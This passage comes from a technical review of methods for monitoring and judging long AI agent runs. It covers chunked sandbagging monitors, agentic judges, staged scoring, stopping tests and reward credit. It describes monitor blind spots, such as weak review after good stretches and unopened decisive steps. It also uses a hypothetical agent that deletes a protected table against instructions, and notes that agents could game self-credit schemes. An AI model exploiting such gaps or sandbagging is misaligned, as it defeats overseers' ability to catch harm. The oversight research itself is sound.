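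This makes it risky to apply the Fellows' figures to newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 may read long transcripts much better than their predecessors, but a developer would have to test them at the lengths it plans to use. *DeFA* (2026) found that long runs were still difficult for GLM-5.2. Using the paper's method, the model identified the exact step at which a failed run went wrong in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps. Part of this drop occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter runs and 1% to 3% in the longer ones.

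### Whole transcripts against chunks

*Using chunked monitoring to detect deception*, a small project completed in a 30-hour sprint, compared reading transcripts whole with reading them in chunks. It used 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from a METR collection. In 260 of them, the agent was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once by reading it whole and once in chunks of 20 messages. For the chunked reading, the transcript's score was the highest score of any chunk. The monitor flagged transcripts that scored above 50.

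Of the cases the direct judge missed, the chunked monitor caught about 93% where the agent left problems partly unsolved, about 86% where it pretended to be a weaker model, and about 45% where it refused to work. The direct judge caught only one case that the chunked monitor missed. Although the chunked monitor made many separate judgments, it raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts.

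GPT-4.1 mini has a context window of a million tokens and found every planted fact in OpenAI's retrieval tests. Its failures on transcripts of 150,000 tokens or less are further evidence that retrieval scores overstate how well a model can monitor. But it is a small, old model, and the project did not compare it with a stronger one. Splitting the transcripts into chunks also did not correct the model's poor judgment. Whether it read transcripts whole or in chunks, it missed all 53 cases in which agents reasoned about irrelevant parts of a task and all 17 in which they gave up early.

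The project thought the gains came from evidence of sandbagging usually being concentrated in a few neighboring messages, but it did not measure this. In the billing example, the customer's instruction and the deletion are 38 hours apart, so no chunk of 20 messages would contain both. An evaluator could fix this by putting the customer's instructions at the start of every chunk. If the instructions took up 2,000 tokens and each chunk had 100,000, this would add only 2% to the reading. It would not help detect a conflict between two of the agent's own actions in different chunks.

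### The cost of reading again

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor partly by how much of the record it sees and how often it checks. Together, these determine how much it has to read. Take a session of 500 actions with 2,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in total. If the monitor reads everything so far after each action, it reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to a million:

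2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 125,250 = 250.5 million tokens.

If the monitor rereads the session from the start only after every fiftieth action, it makes ten readings, of 100,000 tokens, 200,000 and so on up to one million, for a total of 5.5 million tokens. If it reads the session in ten separate chunks of 50 actions instead, the total is one million, because it reads each token once.

The table shows the input cost at Fable 5.2's prices, which are $8 per million tokens without caching, or $10 per million to cache them and $0.20 per million for each rereading.

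| Method | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far, after each action | 250.5 million | $2,004 | $59.90 |
| Everything so far, after every fiftieth action | 5.5 million | $44 | $10.90 |
| Ten separate chunks | 1 million | $8 | No benefit |

Caching makes frequent checks much cheaper, as long as they come within minutes of each other, but it doesn't help the monitor read any better. The figures also exclude the cost of the monitor's reasoning, which it must write 500 times if it checks after every action. The last readings in the first two methods would slightly overflow a million-token window once the evaluator added instructions.

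A monitor that has to stop harm in progress can't always save money by checking less often. Pramod and colleagues measured how many messages passed between an agent first committing to something harmful and completing it. The median was ten in one part of their benchmark and two in the other. A monitor that checked every fifty actions would usually find such harm too late to prevent it, though early enough for a review of the finished session.

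Frequent checks take less compute if a developer runs most of them without a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity as it writes, so the probes need almost no extra compute. They screen all the traffic, and a language model examines only what they flag. A judge that searches the record of a finished session can also read far less than a million tokens.

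## Judges that search the record: the AgentHorizon test

A direct judge decides from the record it is given, while an agentic judge chooses what to open. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, express the difference in formulas. A direct judge computes

ŷ = J(x, C),

where ŷ is the verdict, x is the work under evaluation and C is the other material the evaluator supplies, such as a scoring guide. An agentic judge repeats a loop. At step t it has a state sₜ, which holds the task and its findings so far. It picks an action aₜ, such as opening one screenshot, and gets a result oₜ. It then updates the state,

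sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

and when it stops, it derives the verdict from the last state. Because the judge can choose when to stop, it could pass or fail the three-million-token billing job after reading 50,000 tokens.

That saving matters little if the verdicts get worse. On three tests of paired answers, You and colleagues found that agentic judges had no consistent advantage over models trained to judge without tools. But a pair of answers gives a judge little to search, so these tests don't show how the two kinds of judge compare on long records.

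### Successful runs of the wrong task

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, tested both kinds of judge on long recordings of computer work. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions that differed in a requirement important to success, then carried out both tasks, usually in two applications. The researchers created failures by swapping the recordings within each pair. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though the annotator worked competently and completed the original task.

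One instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, made in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. In the 115-step recording the researchers paired with it, the person draws a pentagon instead of a triangle, then recolors the design and exports it as requested. A judge that checks only for a finished logo in the right format would accept this run.

The annotators made 850 recordings totaling 166 hours. Reviewers kept all 850 swapped items but only 523 of the matching ones, because they could not resolve their doubts about the other 327. That left 1,373 items. The median item has 121 steps, each with a screenshot and an action such as a click, and the longest has 358.

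The researchers also checked whether judges could spot the failures with less information. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not they were swapped. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot did no better than chance. The evidence was usually in the middle of the run.

### Scores with and without tools

Lù and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

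½ × (share of sound runs accepted + share of flawed runs rejected).

Balanced accuracy stops a judge from scoring well by favoring the more common answer. The hard subset has 227 sound runs and 301 flawed ones, so a judge that rejected every run would be right 57% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The researchers had three other models each judge every run eight times, and counted a run as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct.

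The agentic judges worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. The table shows results on the hard subset for three models tested both ways.

| Model | Method | Balanced accuracy | Sound runs accepted | Flawed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools (Codex) | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools (Gemini CLI) | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
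| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 77.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools (OpenCode) | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made almost no difference to Gemini and made Qwen worse. Of the eight models tested with and without tools, four did better with them and four did worse, for an average loss of about one point. The choice of harness can make a bigger difference. Qwen's score dropped from 70.4% in the OpenCode harness to 51.2% in OpenHands, with the same instructions.

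Judges with similar balanced accuracy can suit different purposes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 runs, 800 of them sound, and wants to keep the sound ones as training examples. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 with tools would accept 594 runs, 20 of them flawed, and reject 226 sound ones. Qwen as a direct judge would reject only 50 sound runs, but 77 of the 827 it accepted would be flawed. GPT-5.5 would be the better choice if flawed examples do serious damage, and Qwen if sound examples are scarce.

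All the main agentic judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, where the person does what the instruction asks but also does something costly or risky that it doesn't ask for. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named this type of failure in 24.1% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 12.1%. When runs missed the main goal, both judges rejected them and named the failure type more than 75% of the time. The judges may have rejected some of the other side-effect runs but named the wrong type of failure. In one run, the person completed a project update in Trello and Slack but posted it to a channel for the whole organization. Opus accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

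### Cost and fairness of the comparison

With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per run, about a tenth of the median run's total. It cost $0.40 per run, compared with $0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.66 for Opus 4.7. At that rate, GPT-5.5 could judge the whole benchmark for about $554, whereas the first round of human review alone took 1.7 hours per recording. Although GPT-5.5 opened few screenshots, it processed about 514,000 input tokens per run over 19 tool calls, probably because an agent usually resends its earlier context with each new request.

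The two kinds of judge saw different images. The researchers shrank the direct judges' screenshots to 512 × 332 pixels, and for Gemini and the Qwen models they also merged every four screenshots into one picture. The agentic judges could open the image files themselves. Some of GPT-5.5's improvement may have come from sharper images instead of better selection. Image quality can't explain why Qwen did better without tools, since its images were worse in that setting.

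The hard subset could also be unfair to some agentic judges. The three models that defined it worked with tools, and one was a Qwen model, so the subset may contain many items that Qwen in particular gets wrong when it searches. But Qwen 3.6 27B also scored higher without tools (96.0%) than with them (93.6%) on the easier items, where this bias should have favored searching. The judges' rankings hardly changed when the researchers defined the hard subset with each of the three models separately.

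The benchmark uses recordings of people, which limits what it can show about agents. People finish their tasks in an orderly way, while agents also get stuck in loops, crash or slowly drift from the goal. The runs were also short enough for direct judges to receive up to 300 screenshots in one request. AgentHorizon therefore compares two ways of reading a record that mostly fits in a context window, and does not directly test either on a billing job that exceeds every context window.

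Direct judging has a stronger case when the evaluator needs a judgment on every step. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tried many designs for a judge that identifies which part of a task each step served and whether the step made progress, and settled on sending the entire trajectory in one request. Such a judge can't skip any steps, so it gains little from choosing what to read.

Tools are more helpful when they provide evidence that is missing from the record. For *AJ-Bench* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the files, databases and office documents that agents had left behind and let judges inspect them, while in other tasks the judges could search the web. Agentic judges scored 0.13 higher than direct ones on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and averaged 0.72. In the billing example, such a judge could query the new database to check whether the protected table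 still exists, which is much easier than finding its deletion among three million tokens.

### Querying a record with code

A judge that searches can still fill its own context window with excerpts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. A program stores the long input as a variable and initially shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening text. The model then writes code to search the input, print excerpts or cut it into slices. The code can also make a sub-call, which sends a slice to another language model. The main model sees only the beginning of a long printout, so it has to keep long results in other variables. It repeats this process until it gives a final answer.

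For the billing job, the main model might write a loop that cuts the trajectory into 30 slices of 100,000 tokens. A smaller model could list every deletion and every customer instruction in each slice, and the main model could then compare the lists. A developer could program the same procedure in advance, but the main model writes it after looking at the trajectory and can change it if the first attempt fails.

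Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. They also tried it without sub-calls, so that GPT-5 could search and run code but had to read every excerpt itself.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a few of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
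| Label nearly every entry in a list and combine the labels | 131,000 | 44.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1% | 43.9% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the first task because its context window holds only 272,000 tokens. The full method cost $0.99 per question on average, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would have cost for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. But sub-calls added only about three points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored even higher, 94.0%, when it had the documents in a file. On the pairs task, it scored only 4.8%, even though the input was far shorter.

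An independent reproduction, Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), had mixed results. The method raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% on the labeling task but lowered Kimi K2 from 86.6% to 60.0%. Wang notes that in a zero-score DeepSeek run, the model had found the answers but had not put them in the required format, so the gain probably overstates how much its reading improved. Both models also got worse at finding a single planted fact, which they had done perfectly without the method. For DeepSeek, the average time on that simple task rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds, and to 344.5 seconds when sub-calls could make further sub-calls. Wang used only 20 examples per condition and ran each once, so small differences mean little.

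Newer work suggests that models need training to split inputs well. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Models that used the recursive method often did nearly as well on the long versions as on the short ones. According to the researchers, this is because each call still receives a short, familiar piece of text, however long the whole input is.

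The researchers also trained Qwen3.8-27B on examples of good splitting. Its average score on eight long-input tests rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which it made at least one sub-call rose from 43.2% to 97.4%. The training examples followed programs that Claude Opus 5.5 had proposed after looking at sample tasks from each test. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers on the same practice tasks, without these proposals, its scores improved by about half as much and it still used sub-calls in fewer than half of its runs.

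### Is search a form of decomposition?

Search looks like an alternative to decomposition because a judge can skip most of the record and read the rest in the original. In the book summaries, a model read every passage, and the final summary depended on what it wrote about each. The agent in *You don't need long context* (2026) uses standard text-search commands to find names, quantities or claims, reads a little text around each match, and tries synonyms if it needs more. Only the excerpts enter its context. A judge that worked this way on the billing job could compare the customer's instruction from the second hour with the deletion from the fortieth, without relying on a summary of either.

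The opposite view is that such a judge still divides the evaluation, by question instead of by time. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that does this explicitly. It looks over the available files and screens, lists requirements, gathers evidence on each and combines the findings under fixed rules. A recursive language model can also divide the record and have a separate model judge each slice. The judge then decides how to split the record, which the designers of a summarizing system would otherwise decide in advance.

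The results with and without sub-calls suggest that search can replace decomposition when the evidence is in a few places and the judge can guess how to find them, as it nearly did on the 1,000 documents. When the verdict depends on most of the record, search alone does much worse and the judge has to split the text. For example, a judge could use search to check whether the billing agent deleted a certain table. To find out whether the agent gradually loosened hundreds of tests, it would probably have to split the record, unless all the changes share a searchable word.

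### The step the judge never opens

The main danger of letting a judge choose which steps to open is that it may never open the decisive one. You et al. warn that a verdict can appear well supported even when the search behind it went wrong. Gemma 4 31B is an extreme example from AgentHorizon. It was instructed to open at least one screenshot, and it opened an average of one. Its balanced accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 60.1% when it received all the screenshots directly. Opening more screenshots is not enough, since Claude Haiku 4.5 opened slightly more than Opus 4.7 but scored 52.2%, compared with 76.0% for Opus.

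An agentic judge in AgentHorizon can use the list of actions to decide which screenshots to open, but the list is a weak guide. A judge given the instruction and the actions but no screenshots reached only 57.7%. The instruction helps with errors such as the pentagon, because a judge that reads "triangle" knows to check the shape. It offers no similar clue about unrequested actions, and Opus accepted a 195-step run in which the person had published changelog content that was not requested.

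A system from Microsoft reduces this risk by checking every screenshot at least briefly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model rate each screenshot's relevance to each success criterion, which takes 1,210 ratings for a run with 121 screenshots and ten criteria. The system then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and separately checks for unrequested side effects. It accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs, while one earlier system accepted at least 22% and another at least 45%. Part of the difference may come from the underlying models, since the paper's overview lists GPT-5.2 for the new system and older models for the other two.

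VeriCUA's judge can instead mark a requirement as unknown when it lacks evidence that the requirement was met or unmet. Every finding must cite a check that the judge ran, and the agent's statement that it has finished does not count as proof. When the judge could inspect the machine after a run on the OSWorld benchmark, it gave a verdict on 78% of runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. A judge that read a supplied set of observations in one request gave a verdict on every run, and 73.4% were correct. Sun and colleagues counted undecided runs as failures, which partly explains why their judge accepted only 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for the other judge. For the billing company, "unknown" would show which listed requirements a person still needs to check. As with the simulated bank's ledger, it would not reveal requirements missing from the list.

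## Scoring a run in stages, for review and for training

A judge can also divide a run into stages based on the agent's progress. In the billing job, these could be steps such as copying the data, rewriting the queries, testing the invoices and switching customers over. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each stage when the agent finishes it, uses the score to decide how closely to review the next one, and stops runs that look hopeless. Scores for parts of a run can also help train agents, because they indicate which parts contributed to the result.

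### Whole runs, single steps and false alarms

A verdict on a whole run can hide how the agent reached the result. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent that had to set a reminder called the wrong tool with malformed arguments and found the right one only after several failed attempts. An evaluator that judged the whole run gave it a perfect score because the agent eventually met every requirement.

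Scoring each step separately goes wrong in the other direction. A failed test looks bad on its own, but failed tests are a normal part of debugging. Separate judgments also multiply false alarms, as with the hourly checks of the billing job. If a judge examines 65 steps of a sound run with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48,

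or 48%. With eight stages and the same error rate, it would be about 8%. To keep the chance at 5% over 65 judgments, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%. The evaluator could instead ignore a run until it has two flags, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, but then a violation confined to one step goes unnoticed.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless habit of the agent, it may do so at every step of some runs and at no step of others, so fewer sound runs get a flag than if the errors were independent. A judge may also make more mistakes on a stage than on a step, since it has more to read. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to make fewer judgments, but it can't determine the best number.

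### How DynSTEER finds the stages

Many tasks have several good solutions, so comparing a run with one reference solution would penalize an agent that found another. DynSTEER tries to identify only what every solution needs. Before the run, a language model drafts six plans from the task instructions, the list of tools and the starting state, without access to the reference solution or the final tests. Each plan is a graph of milestones, with arrows showing which ones must come before others. A program discards plans that contain invented tools or circular dependencies, then keeps the milestones that appear in more than half of the remaining plans. The plans also list "minefields", which are fatal actions such as an irreversible deletion.

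During the run, the system compares each completed action with the milestones whose prerequisites the agent has already met. When an action reaches a milestone, the judge receives everything since the last milestone that every route to the new one must pass through (in graph theory, the new milestone's immediate dominator). For example, the billing agent might have to copy the data before it can rewrite the queries or update the invoice templates, but be free to do those two jobs in either order. The evidence for the template stage would then start at the end of the copying, so the judge would see all the work on the templates even if the agent switched between templates and queries.

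The judge scores the stage from 0 to 1 on up to seven dimensions, including progress, safety and recovery from errors. The stage's score is a weighted average of these. The results then determine the review of the next stage:

| Result of the last stage | Review of the next stage |
|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.80, low uncertainty, no fatal action | A program checks error codes and other fixed rules, without a language model |
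| Anything else | A language model scores all dimensions together |
| A dimension scored below 0.60, or its score was very uncertain | Review of that dimension moves up one level |
| A dimension scored below 0.40 | A specialist judge examines that dimension alone, in several passes |

The weights change too. After each stage, the system multiplies a dimension's weight by

exp[(1 − s) + u],

where s is its score and u its uncertainty, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If safety scored 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and efficiency scored 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the factors are about 3.3 and 1.2. Safety then counts 2.7 times as much relative to efficiency as it did before.

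This directs effort where the agent has already had trouble, so a sudden failure after a long good stretch gets the weakest review. If the billing agent works well for 39 hours, a program with fixed rules may be the only check on the hour in which it deletes the table. The minefield list could catch the deletion, but the system writes the list before the run starts, and the customer didn't give the instruction until the second hour. The lists are also incomplete. On the ToolSandbox benchmark, they contained about 75% of the fatal actions human experts had listed.

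To find the first error in a run, an evaluator can look for the first stage with a low score and read the judge's diagnosis, which must cite specific evidence. In the reminder example, one stage scored 0.897 and the next 0.272, so the evaluator can focus on the later of the two. Shi and colleagues support this use with examples but don't report how often it finds the right step.

### Sharper scores, but not necessarily better ones

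Shi and colleagues tested DynSTEER on recorded runs by four models. The runs covered 509 ToolSandbox tasks, such as managing messages and calendars, and 39 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They sampled 100 programming tasks but dropped the 61 whose software environments would not load.

The main measure was a discriminability score,

(σ / μ) × √(share of model pairs whose mean scores differ by more than 1 point),

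where μ is the average of the models' mean scores and σ their standard deviation. On ToolSandbox, the score was 0.0270 with whole-run evaluation and 0.0500 with DynSTEER. For the programming tasks, the corresponding figures were 0.0324 and 0.0857. DynSTEER therefore separates the models more clearly, but this doesn't prove that it ranks them correctly. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from last place to second, and the discriminability score can't tell us which ranking is right.

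Most of the improvement came from stopping runs early. On a sample of 100 ToolSandbox tasks, discriminability was 0.0228 for whole-run evaluation and 0.0528 for the full system. Removing early stopping from the full system lowered it to 0.0286, erasing about four-fifths of the gain. Stopping a struggling run makes it a clear failure, which probably widens the gap between models that often get stuck and models that rarely do.

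The system stops a run after a fatal action, after a stage that scores below 0.40, or when the agent makes no progress for 16 observations. These stops would have saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro, but the team only tested them by replaying finished runs. Some stops would also cut off successful runs. In the reminder example, the low second score triggered a stop in a run that met all its requirements, and the savings figures count the steps skipped by such a stop as saved.

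The review needed fairly few calls to a judging model, equal to 7% to 10% of the number of agent steps on SWE-bench Pro and 18% to 21% on ToolSandbox. The runs were short, with at most 60 tool calls on the programming tasks, so the experiments do not show how well the milestones would work over two days of work.

### Passing a memory from one part to the next

Unlike DynSTEER, Huawei's STITCH system splits a run into stages without needing a plan of the task. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses STITCH to select training data from coding runs, many of which are too long for the judging model's context window. A simple statistical model first discards unpromising runs, using features such as the share of successful tool calls. A Trajectory Analysis Agent then examines the rest in three steps.

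The agent first cuts the run into batches at safe split points, such as just after a tool returns its result or when the user gives a new instruction. It avoids cutting between an action and its result, because an action without its result can look like a mistake. It cuts at the first safe point after a batch reaches the minimum length, or at the maximum length if it finds none.

Next comes the "map" step. The judge reads batch Bₖ together with a short memory of the earlier batches, mₖ₋₁, and produces

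(Sₖ, mₖ) = f(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁).

Here Sₖ is a list of the subtasks in the batch, each with a summary and a quality score from 1 to 10, and mₖ is the updated memory for the next batch. In the final "reduce" step, a model reads only the lists and assesses the whole run, for example whether the agent completed the task or kept repeating the same steps without progress.

With the memory, the judge could connect the customer's instruction in the second hour of the billing job with the deletion in the fortieth, which it couldn't do by reading chunks separately. But every update to the memory has to keep the instruction. If each batch holds 100,000 tokens, the memory is updated about 23 times before the judge reaches the deletion. If each update keeps the instruction 99% of the time, the chance that it is still there is 0.99²³, or 79%.

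The batch scores also let STITCH keep good parts of a bad run. If an agent diagnoses a bug well but fails to fix it, the diagnosis can still be a useful training example. The table compares STITCH with rejection sampling, which generally means training on successful runs. The figures are the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
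|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

STITCH did better for all four models, with much larger gains for the two weaker ones. On a set of Java tasks using Huawei's own coding agent, it raised MiniMax M2.5's score from 37.5% to 43.75%, while rejection sampling reached 38.3%. The results show that careful selection helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from splitting runs and carrying a memory between the parts, because Ye and colleagues tested the statistical filter and the Trajectory Analysis Agent only together.

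*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, also from Huawei, which shortens each run to fit a fixed limit of 50,000 characters so that a model can judge it in a single request. A program removes repetition and shortens long outputs, cutting the least from steps that look like errors. In tests on 73 failed runs, LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx, a method that makes several requests per run. With the same judging model, it also more often pointed to a step within three steps of the failure that people had marked (83% against 45% on one of the two datasets). Some of this lead may come from naming several suspect steps per run, which gives more chances of a match. Because all the runs were failures, the tests don't measure how often LiteTrajEval would raise a false alarm.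 The character limit would also be very tight for the billing job, whose three million tokens are roughly 12 million characters.

### Checkpoint review in practice

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that tries to improve the models that rank advertisements. The agent stops at the end of each stage so that an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session.

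| The agent has finished | The engineer reviews | The engineer can |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | The proposed techniques and the reasons for them | Approve one or substitute another |
| Planning | The list of experiments and the computing budget | Confirm or renegotiate the plan |
| Running experiments | The results and statistical analysis | Confirm them before the agent writes a proposal |
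| Writing the proposal | The proposal | Revise it and send it through the normal review |

The engineer never has to read the full record. The checkpoints come before steps that are influential or need a lot of computing, so the engineer can drop a bad idea before the agent uses computing time on it. Gao and colleagues report that engineers completed several times as many rounds of experiments per week as before, and that the best configuration reduced one model's prediction error by 2.56%. They did not run the agent without checkpoints, so these results provide little evidence about the value of the reviews. In their account of what went wrong, automatic checks caught calls to nonexistent functions, and an automatic rule reran experiments with unstable results.

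Another documented case suggests what checkpoint reviewers might miss. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) followed one operator using coding agents on one platform. Staging, which means trying changes in a test environment before release, worked well for behavior the operator could observe directly. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator had to rely on evidence the software itself produced. In the billing job, a reviewer could easily check a sample invoice at each checkpoint and still not know that the nightly backup had stopped working. Neither case compares the same work with and without checkpoint review, so evidence on how well it works is limited.

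People may also use their checkpoints to steer the work without checking it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long research program. People set the question and the budget, fixed a problem with how the agent waited for jobs, and told it to try bolder ideas when progress stalled. They left the interpretation of results to the agent.

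For agents whose actions affect the outside world, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends putting checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. A review after a payment comes too late to prevent it. By this standard, the billing agent should stop before it deletes a table or switches customers to the new system, regardless of when it was last reviewed. Fixed checkpoints can be many actions apart. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab that places human checkpoints at discrete points in a task, so longer tasks have more actions between checkpoints.

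*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. That saves reviewers' time, but a good record on routine work is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a rare and dangerous action. DynSTEER's light review after a good stage has the same weakness.

### Deciding when to stop a run

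If a model reviews the run, the developer also needs a rule for when its judgments justify stopping the agent. Checking after every step creates the false-alarm problem again, and a low threshold for stopping could end many sound runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a statistical test that remains valid however often the model checks the run.

The method starts with runs whose outcomes the developer already knows. It learns how a judge's scores typically develop in successful and failed runs. During a new run, it computes after each step t

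Mₜ = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success).

A value of 10 means that the scores so far are ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. The method finds the highest value that each known successful run reached at any step, then sets the threshold at a level that only a small share of those runs exceeded. Because it uses each run's highest value, the threshold already allows for the repeated checks.

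On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. Their method flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones. Applying the same limit directly to the judge's scores caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successful runs. On a mathematics test, early stopping used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers.

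The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, and collecting enough old runs can take a lot of agent time. To be 95% confident that the test will flag at most 5% of sound runs, the developer needs at least 59 successful examples, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. At two days each, 59 billing jobs would take 118 days of agent time.

### One reward for thousands of steps

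Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. The reward gives little information about which steps helped. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A typical run has about a dozen actions, and only two or three change anything important. In a run of thousands of steps, the useful ones are much harder to pick out.

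GRPO, a widely used training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including detours and mistakes that the agent later corrected, and every step of a failed attempt less likely, including the good ones. If all eight attempts have the same result, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 59% to 64% of the groups in preliminary ALFWorld experiments.

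A long run may also exceed the context window used in training. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents SUPO, a method that splits the run at each compaction, where the agent writes a summary of its work so far. Each stretch becomes a separate sub-trajectory for training. It begins with the task and the previous summary, continues with the tool calls, and ends with the next summary.

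All the sub-trajectories share the final reward, and training improves the summaries along with the tool use. In one exercise, the agent had to compare the heights of pairs of students and count the pairs that met a condition. Before training, its summary gave the current count but not which pairs it had already compared. After training, the summary also included the last pair checked and the next one to try.

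On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, SUPO reached 53% accuracy, compared with 39% for GRPO. Both used a window of 64,000 tokens, but SUPO could fill it three times. On a set of tasks that involve many function calls, SUPO scored 47.7% with eight windows of 4,000 tokens, while GRPO scored 44.5% with a single window of 32,000. Splitting a run did not hurt training and may have helped. But it solves only the problem of length, because a stretch of a successful run in which the agent wasted time still gets the same credit as the one in which it found the answer.

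### Using a diagnosis to assign credit

The agent's summaries can also indicate which steps mattered. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite the steps that contained important evidence whenever it summarizes. Training then gives the cited steps of successful runs more credit. An agent could abuse this by citing everything, so the method compares attempts at the same task. A search gets extra credit if it is cited repeatedly in successful attempts and never in failed ones, no bonus if it is cited in both, and a larger penalty if it is cited repeatedly only in failed ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the best competing method by 8.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, or about seven and five of the test's 83 questions.

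A separate judge can make the selection instead. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agentic judge reads a successful run and searches the failed attempts at the same task for a mistake that several of them share. It then picks the shortest part of the successful run that avoids or solves that mistake, and that part receives extra credit.

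FAULT, Zhu and colleagues' method, turns written diagnoses into penalties for individual steps. After each run, the agent reads its own record and lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation for each. A program discards any entry whose quotation does not appear at that step. This catches invented evidence, but the agent could still quote a good action and call it an error.

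The method therefore sets a price for each type of error. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates how strongly each type goes with failure. The most damaging type has a price of 1, and a type that does not go with failure costs nothing. Suppose a 20-step run has an error with a price of 1 at step 4 and one with a price of 0.5 at step 11. Its total penalty is

λ × (1 × 1/20 + 0.5 × 1/20) = 0.075λ,

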